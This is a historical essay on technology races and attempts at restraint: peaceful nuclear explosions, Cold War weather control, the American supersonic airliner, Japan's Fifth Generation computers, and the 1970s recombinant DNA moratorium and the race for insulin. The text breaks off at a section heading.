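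The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, forbids countries without nuclear weapons from making them or any "other nuclear explosive devices". In return, under Article V, these countries should share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. A country that wanted a harbour could ask a nuclear power to do the blasting, and would not have to pay for the research behind it.

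Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a sensible way to handle a civilian exemption, because it offered countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without giving them the devices. In practice, it also required very little of the nuclear powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency held technical meetings and drew up procedures, but no nuclear power ever carried out an explosion for another country under the article.

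India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unfair to countries without the bomb. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Its government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" to study uses such as mining and earth-moving, and said it did not intend to make weapons. The explosion was underground, so it did not obviously break the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty either. India also claimed that it had kept its promise to Canada to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes.

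Canada and Pakistan rejected this. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his country would not give in to nuclear blackmail. The American response was milder. Washington had already told India that it saw no difference between a peaceful explosive and a weapon, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger saw little to gain from a public quarrel after the test.

Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian scientists, admitted in 1997 that the 1974 device had been a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful". India tested again in 1998 and called those devices weapons. It would probably have tested in 1974 even without the example of Plowshare, but the United States, through Plowshare, had helped to popularise the idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion, which gave India a respectable way to describe the test.

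### The Soviet programme and the treaty of 1976

The Soviet Union started later than the United States but ran a much larger program. In *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (1998), Milo Nordyke, who had worked on Plowshare at Livermore, counted 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Soviet engineers used them to make underground storage cavities and increase production from oil and gas fields. They set off 39 to map the earth's crust by recording how the shock waves travelled through deep rock.

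Some of the Soviet explosions worked. In 1966, engineers at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan drilled a hole beside a gas well that had been on fire for nearly three years and exploded a 30-kiloton device in it. The blast squeezed the well shut, and the fire went out in less than half a minute. Other explosions leaked and contaminated the ground. Because the Soviet government owned the land, the gas and the newspapers, its programme met less local opposition than Plowshare and had less trouble finding customers.

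The Soviet Union had once resisted an exemption for peaceful explosions, but it now wanted one to protect its own working programme. In July 1974 it and the United States signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons and left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement. Without that agreement, either side could have tested a 500-kiloton warhead and claimed the explosion was for a peaceful purpose, such as digging a canal.

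The separate treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, mostly closed this gap by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to any single peaceful explosion. Engineers could still set off a group of charges totalling up to 1,500 kilotons if observers could measure each one. For any group totalling more than 150 kilotons, the other country could send observers to the site. The Soviet Union had refused for years to let foreign inspectors near its tests, so the civilian exemption helped set a useful precedent for on-site inspection.

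Peaceful explosions also caused some delay. The negotiators took almost two years to finish the second treaty, and the American government would not bring the first into force without it. Neither treaty came into force until December 1990, but most of the remaining fourteen and a half years of delay had other causes, including President Carter's attempt to get a complete ban instead and President Reagan's complaint that the United States could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

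### From Brezhnev's concession to China's

Carter's talks with Britain and the Soviet Union on a complete test ban, which began in 1977, come close to a natural experiment. The Soviet Union at first insisted on exempting peaceful explosions. The Americans replied that nobody had found a way to carry one out without learning something useful for weapons. In November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to stop peaceful explosions as part of a treaty.

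The exemption was probably not the main obstacle, because no agreement followed soon. The talks continued until 1980 and then lapsed. American weapons laboratories and military chiefs said they needed tests to be sure that old warheads still worked. The two sides also argued over monitoring stations, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended what goodwill remained. A complete ban took another sixteen years, and for most of that time peaceful explosions had little to do with the delay.

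Peaceful nuclear explosions came up again when test ban negotiations resumed in Geneva in 1994. China asked for an exemption, arguing that a developing country should not have to give up a technology that might be useful one day. No other nuclear power supported it. China had never carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion, but it was in the middle of a series of weapons tests, so it had a good reason to prolong the talks. On 6 June 1996 its ambassador, Sha Zukang, dropped the demand in exchange for a promise to revisit the question later. China tested a weapon two days later and another on 29 July, and then stopped testing.

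The timing suggests that China's demand may have been a delaying tactic. It may also have been something to trade for stricter limits on inspections, which China wanted. Either way, it probably delayed the talks by months at most, and the negotiators had harder disputes to settle, such as which countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature that September, bans all nuclear explosions. Ten years after the treaty takes effect, a conference can consider allowing peaceful ones if a member asks. Every country at the conference would have to agree, and the explosions could have no military benefit. The treaty still lacks some of the 44 ratifications it needs, so the ten-year period has not begun.

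## Weather control, supersonic airliners and Fifth Generation computers: races that ended, 1946–1993

Cloud seeding, like the atomic bomb, seemed to give people power over nature. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, New York, put dry ice into a home freezer and saw his breath turn into millions of ice crystals. That November he dropped six pounds of dry ice from a plane into a cloud over Massachusetts, and streaks of snow appeared along a three-mile path. According to Fleming's *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (2006), Schaefer's boss was on the phone to the New York Times before the plane landed.

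The method, known as cloud seeding, works because water droplets in a cloud can be supercooled, meaning they stay liquid well below freezing point. Dry ice freezes some of them by chilling them further. Silver iodide, which a colleague of Schaefer's tried soon afterwards, has crystals shaped much like ice, so water freezes onto them. The new ice crystals take moisture from the droplets around them until they are heavy enough to fall. Seeding therefore needs a cloud that holds supercooled water and would not have dropped it anyway, and it can't make rain from a clear sky.

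Schaefer's boss, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Irving Langmuir, talked of turning the dry Southwest into farmland. In 1948, according to Smithsonian magazine, he wrote that there was a reasonable chance of being able to "abolish most damage effects from hurricanes" within a year or two. The previous October, his team had seeded a hurricane off the Atlantic coast, which then turned and hit Savannah, Georgia. The Science History Institute attributes the turn to natural steering currents, but Langmuir kept claiming he could control hurricanes. When a young meteorologist, Charles Hosler, told him in 1951 that forecasters had predicted the turn, Langmuir called him too stupid to deserve an explanation, as Hosler remembered it.

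Commercial rainmakers sold cloud seeding before scientists agreed on whether it worked. In the early 1950s they were seeding nearly a tenth of US land, and farmers and water districts were paying them $3 million to $5 million a year. New York City hired a rainmaker during a drought and at first said that he had succeeded. After people in the Catskill Mountains filed 169 claims for flooding and other damage, worth more than $2 million, the city commissioned a survey to show that the seeding had not worked.

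### The fear of Soviet weather

General Electric was worried about lawsuits too, and passed its research to the military, which had its own uses in mind. Weather over Europe mostly moves east, so seeded clouds might carry floods or drought into the Soviet Union, which could do little in return. General George Kenney, head of the Strategic Air Command, said the first nation to control rainfall would "dominate the globe".

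This rival-gain argument became much more prominent after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. That December the Washington Post ran a front-page story by Heseltine, *Cold War May Spawn Weather-Control Race*, about American scientists who feared that the Soviet Union would win a "fair-weather monopoly". Henry Houghton, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shuddered to think what would happen if the Soviet Union found a workable method first. Edward Teller, the promoter of nuclear harbours, had asked senators to imagine the Soviet Union changing its own rainfall only to feed its people, and damaging America's in the process. His example made even a rival's peaceful use of weather control a reason for alarm.

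The article also gave good reasons for doubt. Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the US Weather Bureau, knew Soviet meteorologists about as well as any American did. He told Heseltine that their seeding experiments had been modest, with much the same results as American ones. He was concerned only that the Soviet Union was expanding basic research and training far more meteorologists. Fourteen months later the CIA's *Soviet Weather Control* (1959), a briefing for the National Security Council, described a relatively large Soviet effort of 200 scientists over ten years but reported no significant advances. Harper (2017), in *Make It Rain*, describes a Soviet institute director who suggested that an umbrella was the best device for controlling the weather.

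The Soviet Union was a real rival, but it was not ahead. Some of the people raising the alarm also stood to gain from it, because they wanted more money for meteorology. Houghton had hesitated to support anything beyond basic research in the early 1950s, and the Soviet threat seems to have made him more willing.

The federal government spent about $300 million on weather control research in the decades after 1960, partly because of the Soviet threat and partly for benefits that Americans would have wanted without it. Droughts in the 1950s and 1960s had made people anxious about water. The Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams in the West, received the most federal support. Its programme, Skywater, was meant to fill its reservoirs, and western senators backed it. Other agencies tried to stop lightning from starting forest fires and to weaken hurricanes.

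### Rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In March 1967 American aircraft began regularly seeding clouds over Laos and Vietnam to turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud. By 1972 they had flown about 2,600 missions and released more than 47,000 canisters of silver iodide. President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, had warned him that people would accuse the United States of opening a "Pandora's box", but Johnson went ahead in secret.

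Early in 1967 an American team had secretly used the same technique over India, seeding clouds to relieve a drought that threatened to cause a famine. The seeded clouds swelled into a distinctive shape, and anyone who saw that shape over Vietnam might have guessed that clouds were being seeded there too. Harper gives this as one reason the Indian project ended, so in this case the military use helped to stop the civilian one.

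Nobody knows how well the seeding over Laos and Vietnam worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, without measurements on the ground, that it had increased rainfall by 30%. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 1974 that the results were "limited and unverifiable".

Journalists had exposed the operation by then, and many scientists were appalled. In July 1972 the American government renounced hostile climate modification, even if it later proved feasible. The Soviet Union then took the issue to the United Nations, which embarrassed Washington. The resulting convention opened for signature in May 1977, and FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention* records that the US Senate approved it in 1979 by 98 votes to none.

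The convention bans hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, the negotiators recorded separately that they took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. An army that flooded one road for a week might therefore not break the treaty.

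The convention also exempts environmental modification for peaceful purposes. This exemption caused much less trouble in practice than the one for peaceful nuclear explosions, probably because generals did not much want the weapon. In principle it is just as awkward, since a pilot who learns to seed clouds over a reservoir could do the same over an enemy's road. The weapon was also easier to ban because there was little evidence that it worked.

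### Whether seeding worked

Civilian research was already losing funding before the treaty. In fiscal year 1974, federal spending on weather modification research fell by 24%, while other federal research spending rose by 11%. Harper describes several causes: wetter years had made the need less urgent, no agency wanted to lead the whole effort, and officials had hurried into practical projects before scientists understood clouds well enough. Funding fell just as the scientists were making progress.

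They had a difficult statistical problem, because storms vary so much. Suppose that the standard deviation of rainfall between storms, a measure of how much they differ, is as large as the average, and that seeding adds 10%. If researchers seed *n* storms and leave *n* others alone, chance alone will typically make the two averages differ by √(2/*n*) of the average rainfall. For the effect of seeding to be twice that size,

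√(2/*n*) = 0.05, so *n* = 800.

Experimenters would need 1,600 suitable storms, and even then they would miss the effect of seeding about half the time. Comparing the target with nearby unseeded areas reduces the number of storms needed, but a trial that lasts a few winters can still easily mislead. Rangno (2025), whose subtitle begins "How we fooled ourselves", looks back in *Cloud Seeding History* at the most ambitious American trial of seeding over mountains. It ran in Colorado from 1970 to 1975 with up to 87 recording gauges.

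Seeding hurricanes was a clearer failure. Scientists eventually concluded that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to do much, and that unseeded hurricanes often weakened in the same way as seeded ones.

Seeding does work in some clouds. In 2017 researchers in Idaho used radar to watch snow form along the track of a seeding aircraft. Nobody is sure how much seeding adds over a whole season. In December 2024 GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, reported estimates ranging from 0 to 20% more rain or snow. Nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million in total on seeding that year, according to GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026). Seeding is a sensible gamble for a dry state if the water is cheap enough, but it falls far short of eliminating hurricanes.

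### An airliner faster than sound

The race to build a supersonic airliner is a useful comparison because Congress stopped the American project while both rival projects were ahead. In June 1963 President Kennedy asked the country to pay for a supersonic airliner to "maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft". Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American, a leading American airline, had just taken options on six. The American project was mainly civilian, although Kennedy's announcement also reassured the US Air Force, which had recently lost a supersonic bomber.

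Supporters expected to sell about 500 supersonic airliners, and feared that losing the market would damage American prestige, the balance of payments and the aircraft industry. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book on scientists as government advisers, compares the decision to the nuclear arms race, in that officials seemed to realise the technology was premature but felt that competition left them no choice. The research institute that supplied Kennedy's market estimates had itself found "no economic justification" for the project.

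Kennedy told Congress that the government could change or end the project if the engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft would not be profitable, or if its noise would disturb the public too much. The main concern was the sonic boom, the bang that people on the ground hear from the shock wave of an aircraft flying faster than sound. It can be heard in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by exposing Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained.

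Boeing planned wings that swung back in flight, but the machinery was too heavy. The aircraft's design weight grew from Kennedy's target of 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and its expected sonic boom when cruising rose to a third above his limit. One official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the project when he took office in 1969. A panel of outside experts recommended ending it. The government's own committee was also very critical, and one of its panels reported that the foreign threat was not materialising, because Concorde would be noisy and expensive to run. In September Nixon went ahead anyway, saying, "I want the United States to continue to lead the world in air transport." Primack and von Hippel think that all three of Kennedy's conditions for stopping had been met. The conditions had little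 effect because the president could decide whether to act on them, and his administration tried to keep the unfavourable reports confidential.

### The votes of 1971

The opposition had started small. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran in his evenings and weekends. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones", and the league grew to about 4,000 members. By 1970 a larger coalition of environmental groups had joined the campaign, and some members of Congress objected to the cost.

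In December 1970 the Senate rejected more money for the project, and a compromise kept it going until March. The House then voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate did the same by 51 to 46. In May the House narrowly voted to revive the project, but the Senate refused. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars, and HistoryLink puts the resulting layoffs at 7,500.

MiGFlug's *The Boeing 2707* calls the environmental argument decisive, particularly the fear that exhaust from high-flying aircraft would damage the ozone layer. That may overstate ozone's role, because the warning reached Congress only in the last weeks before the vote. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the sonic boom the key to the opposition's victory. By 1971 the administration had promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States, which might have answered the objection.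 But many of the FAA's sales forecasts had assumed supersonic flight over land, so the promise made the economics worse.

The project ended even though its rivals, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, had both been flying for more than a year. Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* suggested that foreign competition might force a future Congress to start again.

The United States lost the race to build a supersonic airliner but kept its lead in airliners for decades. A Soviet Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and the model carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978. Concorde entered service in 1976 and used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a jumbo jet with four times as many passengers. Only the British and French national airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003. Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

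Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST* disputes the usual lesson, blaming the lack of an SST more on politics and established business interests than on cost. Supporters have another chance to test this, because in June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the ban on supersonic flight over land with a noise standard. He argued that the old rules had ceded leadership to foreign adversaries, although no country had a supersonic airliner in service.

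### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo to hear its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with many more transistors. The new machines were supposed to reason, understand speech and translate languages. The planners also expected them to save energy, make offices more productive and help an ageing society.

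The ten-year programme began in April 1982 and relied on logic programming. If a computer using this method stores the rule that every pump in a building runs on circuit 4, and is then told that the circuit has failed, it can work out that the pumps have stopped, even if no programmer wrote instructions for that case. The Japanese planned to build machines with many processors that could draw large numbers of such conclusions at once.

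The planners had invited other countries to cooperate, but many of their guests came away seeing Japan as a competitor. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European delegations concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. The fear was reasonable, since Japanese companies had already taken much of the memory chip market from American ones.

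In the United States, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that knowledge would become the main source of national wealth and that Japan might control the machines that processed it. They called for a large American response. Feigenbaum was a leading researcher in the field, but he had also helped to found companies that sold expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis.

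Governments responded quickly. *Project START* describes the new European programmes as answers to "Japan's challenge". The Japanese figure below comes from the encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*.

| Programme | Started | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | ¥57 billion ($320 million) in total |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
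| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million over five years, with £150 million from industry |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half from industry |

American companies also set up a joint research company in Texas. The United States alone spent about three times as much as Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project that had frightened Americans.

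Only the American government programme was mainly military. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky Pentagon research, planned a driverless vehicle for the army, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage a battle. DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting better AI, and defence budgets were growing fast under President Reagan. Competition from Japan probably affected the size and timing of Strategic Computing more than its aims. It was a very useful argument in Congress, because even members who knew little about logic programming were familiar with Japanese competition in the car industry.

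None of the programmes built the reasoning machine that its supporters had described. DARPA's vehicle followed a road at walking pace in 1985, but shadows confused it, and the agency dropped it a few years later. The market for expert systems slumped in the late 1980s, partly because the programs were expensive to update and failed on cases their rules did not cover. A new manager at DARPA cut spending on AI in 1987. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of Britain's main computer manufacturer, roughly the outcome Alvey had been meant to prevent.

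Japan's researchers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers were improving so fast. The ministry gave the software away to anyone who asked. The New York Times reported that the project had at least trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. The main research phase ended in March 1993.

Some benefits came later. DARPA funded early work on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, and European governments continued to pay companies and universities to do research together. Computers that converse and translate well eventually arrived too, but they learned from enormous amounts of text instead of following rules that experts had written. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that such machines would matter, but wrong about how they would work, when they would arrive and which country to worry about.

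### What people believed when the races ended

The computer race ended mostly because the machines disappointed people. It doesn't count as restraint under the definition used here, because nobody decided to give up a reasoning computer they could have had. Much of weather control ended the same way. Langmuir's promise lost support gradually over nearly thirty years, and no single vote or treaty ended it.

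Governments showed restraint when they banned weather warfare, but they gave up only a weapon of doubtful value. The convention still allowed civilian cloud seeding, which some of them were paying for at the time, so they could keep pursuing rain for farmers. The ban is therefore weak evidence that governments would give up something they badly wanted.

Of these races, the supersonic airliner comes closest to one that was stopped while many people still believed in its promise. Nearly half of each chamber of Congress voted to continue, and nobody seriously doubted that such an aircraft could fly, because two were already flying. But the people who had studied its commercial promise most carefully had little faith in it. Government reviews had been questioning whether it would make a profit since before Kennedy's announcement.

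The benefit was also fairly easy to do without. A faster airliner would have saved a few hours for people who could afford the fare, while everyone under its route would have heard the sonic boom. Hardly anyone could argue that delay would do serious harm, because no lives depended on faster flights. Supporters had to rely on arguments about jobs, exports and national leadership, and these arguments lost much of their force once Concorde looked like a bad investment. Congress might have found it much harder to stop a project that promised to cure cancer.

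## Genetic engineering from the 1974 moratorium to commercial insulin

In 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists worldwide to put off some of the most exciting experiments in their field, including a few that might help explain cancer. The experiments used recombinant DNA. To make it, a researcher cuts a gene out of one organism's DNA and joins it to a vector, a small piece of DNA that bacteria can copy. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the gene and sometimes also make the protein it codes for, such as a human hormone.

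The usual host was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. When Berg's student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course, one of her teachers, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria would spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but he dropped the experiment. Other scientists worried about bacteria that would make toxins or resist antibiotics.

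The benefits were just as easy to imagine. Another Stanford student, Peter Lobban, suggested in 1969 that bacteria could make human hormones. In 1973 John Morrow, working with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), put frog genes into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied them. In May 1974 the New York Times reported that bacteria might soon be "growing large supplies of insulin for diabetics". Enthusiasts also expected new vaccines, and crops that could take nitrogen from the air and so need no fertiliser.

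At a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued bluntly that safety precautions would slow down cancer research, and that even five or ten deaths might be "a small price for the number of lives that would be saved". Berg told the same meeting that failing to define the hazards would be playing "Russian roulette" with the health of people who trusted scientists to judge the risks.

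### The moratorium and Asilomar

In July 1974, eleven scientists published an appeal asking researchers to defer two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to a vector. The scientists admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that a halt would postpone some worthwhile work.

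According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists protested. Time's *Doomsday* compared it to a request a few physicists made in 1939, when they asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Unlike the physicists, who wanted to keep Germany behind, the biologists asked all their rivals to stop with them.

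The 1974 moratorium was fairly easy to follow. It was temporary, and few laboratories could do the experiments it covered anyway. It also allowed the most commercially promising work, putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, as long as researchers weighed their plans carefully.

Some of the signatories had commercial prospects too. Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, had read about the frog genes in the New York Times and persuaded Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen described the invention to Reimers's office a month before the letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent on behalf of Cohen and Boyer that November. Yi writes that few researchers knew of the application before the next meeting, and that Berg worried publicity might derail the discussion of safety.

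That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Of its 155 participants, 21 were journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* describes most of the others as people doing or planning such research, or experts on its hazards. In a show of hands, nearly all of them agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had told them at the start that they would not discuss human genetic engineering or the military uses of the technique.

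Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the agreed principle that riskier experiments should have stricter precautions. Precautions should start strict and change as evidence came in. Researchers should still put off a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers acknowledged that the technique had no practical application yet, but saw "every reason to believe" that it would have one.

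### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, released its own rules on 23 June 1976. The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that they were stricter than Asilomar's. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that the rules combined two kinds of barrier.

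Physical containment had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good practice. P2 and P3 added equipment such as safety cabinets, and a P3 laboratory also kept its air pressure low so that air flowed inward. P4 required an isolated building like those armies used for germ-warfare research.

Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used the normal laboratory strain. EK2 used bacteria or vectors so weakened that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people.

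The rules set both levels according to where the DNA came from. A random mixture of fragments from a bird or a rat required P3 with EK2. Human fragments required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had yet produced an EK3 system, so work with human fragments could be done only in the few P4 laboratories.

The guidelines made one small civilian exemption because of the promised benefits. Researchers could not grow more than ten litres of bacteria known to make a harmful product, but the NIH's advisory committee could waive the limit for work "of direct societal benefit". There was no such exemption for crops and other organisms meant for the outdoors. The guidelines banned every deliberate release, although they acknowledged that some useful applications would need one.

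At first the rules bound only NIH-funded scientists. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but they never became law. Agencies could enforce them only on researchers who took federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and private companies could choose whether to comply.

Some people thought this was not enough. In the summer of 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council held crowded hearings, halted all P3 and P4 work in the city, and asked a committee of residents to study the question. The members included an engineer, a nurse and the philosopher Sheldon Krimsky, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. After hearing evidence for months, they recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra precautions, and early in 1977 the council agreed. Its ordinance also covered private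 companies, which the NIH could not regulate.

### The race for insulin

Doctors had been treating diabetes with insulin from pigs and cattle since the 1920s. It worked well for most patients, although some were allergic to it, and Eli Lilly, the main American supplier, worried that slaughterhouses might not always provide enough. Few diabetics in rich countries were dying because they lacked human insulin, so the argument that delay would harm patients was weaker than the newspapers suggested. The reasons to be first were much stronger, because the winners could expect patents, a contract with Lilly and fame.

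*Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) follows three teams. The two university teams started from messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. This method could teach them how natural genes work, but it also brought them under the strict parts of the guidelines.

At UCSF, William Rutter and Howard Goodman began with rat insulin. In January 1977 their colleague Axel Ullrich used a vector called pBR322 after hearing by telephone that the NIH had approved it. The rules required both approval by the advisory committee and certification by the NIH's director, but so far the committee had only approved it provisionally and the director had not certified it. The laboratory learned on 4 February that the vector was not certified, but went on studying the bacteria containing it until early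 March. Ullrich destroyed them on 19 March. The NIH certified a different vector on 18 April, and on 23 May the university announced that its scientists had used that vector to clone the rat insulin gene. Nobody mentioned the first attempt until the journal *Science* exposed it in September.

Cook-Deegan points out in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that the forbidden vector was technically safer than the permitted one. The breach therefore endangered nobody, but it may have saved time, since obeying the rules would have meant a three-month wait. The advisory committee met four times a year, while the laboratories sometimes worked around the clock. Yi quotes an observer of Boyer's laboratory who found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

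In 1995 a federal judge found that the published data had come from the forbidden vector after all, and that the scientists had kept using it for commercial reasons. Goodman had approached both Lilly and the new company Genentech within two weeks of the discovery. The judge ruled the university's patent unenforceable, but the Federal Circuit reversed that part of the decision in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997).

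Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard lost time because work with rat genes required a P3 laboratory, and Cambridge banned P3 work until early 1977. In October 1977, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer than UCSF on similar experiments. Gilbert's team caught up in 1978 by getting bacteria to make and secrete rat insulin. Secretion would have made the insulin easier to collect.

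Work with human insulin DNA required P4 containment. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for four members of his team to spend a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. The attempt failed because their genetic material had been contaminated before they left, and they found out too late to start again. In their own laboratory they could have repeated the work the following week. Ullrich took human material to a Lilly laboratory in France, where the rules were slightly looser, but contamination ruined his attempt too.

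Genentech avoided the problem by using a synthetic gene. Boyer, who had founded the company in April 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson, did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. The guidelines classified DNA by the organism it came from, so they did not cover a gene that chemists had assembled from laboratory chemicals. Genentech hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to make one. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

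Insulin suited this approach because it is small. It consists of two chains with 51 amino acids between them, and DNA uses three letters for each amino acid, so the chemists needed only

51 × 3 = 153

letters, plus a few to mark where each chain starts and stops. An earlier synthetic gene had taken 24 researchers at MIT nine years, but Itakura had cut the work to weeks. The team practised on somatostatin, a simpler hormone, and succeeded in August 1977. It then made the two insulin chains in separate bacteria and joined them together. Swanson sent two of his scientists to City of Hope with the instruction "Don't come back until it's done", and on 24 August 1978 they had human insulin. Lilly signed a contract with Genentech shortly afterwards.

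The rules clearly influenced who won and how, but it is less certain that they decided the result. Stern thinks Ullrich would have finished behind Genentech even if all had gone well in France, although Gilbert might have come close. Genentech also had an advantage because it wanted only a product, while the universities were training students and trying to understand genes. A benefit of the guidelines was that they pushed the most commercial of the three teams towards a method with almost none of the suspected hazards.

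### Why the 1977 bills failed

In March 1977, when protesters at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington sang "We shall not be cloned", most people expected Congress to pass a law regulating the research. Members introduced sixteen bills, two before the protest and the rest over the next few years, but none passed. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have given control of the research to a new national commission. Even some scientists wanted a law, because it might overrule stricter local bans like the one in Cambridge.

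New evidence about the hazards probably did the most to weaken support for the bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman reported that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not turn into an epidemic germ. Cohen then produced evidence that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own without a scientist's help, which made the technique seem less unnatural. Kennedy cited Cohen's work when he withdrew his support for his own bill in September.

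That evidence reached Congress through people who wanted the bills to fail. Cohen was campaigning against legislation and had a patent pending. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a vigorous lobbying effort. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it and, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), campaigned against any law. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the chairman's summary of the Falmouth meeting was more reassuring than the discussion itself, because some participants still worried that the laboratory strain might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria. The lobbyists had an interest in the outcome, but they seem to have been right on the main point.

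The promised cures also helped. Cook-Deegan writes that the first cloned genes shifted attention from possible risks to obvious benefits. In November 1977, before Genentech had published the result, Berg and the president of the National Academy of Sciences told a Senate hearing about the bacteria that made somatostatin. Kennedy had given up his bill by then, so this success cannot explain his decision, but it may have discouraged others from trying again.

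Fear of foreign competition is harder to detect at this stage. Opponents of the bills warned that a strict law would drive research abroad, and according to Singer's summary, Britain's rules banned no experiment outright. But alarm about Japanese and European biotechnology companies mostly came in the 1980s, after the bills had failed. Fear of foreign competition better explains why governments kept loosening their rules, and Wright considers it a major factor in that.

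Luck also mattered. The UCSF scientists knew in March that they had broken the rules, and told a senior NIH official informally, but the public did not find out until the end of September. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out in the spring, Congress might have passed a stricter and less flexible law. Legislators were then deciding whether to trust scientists to regulate themselves, and they did not know about the violation.

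### Looser rules and the first product

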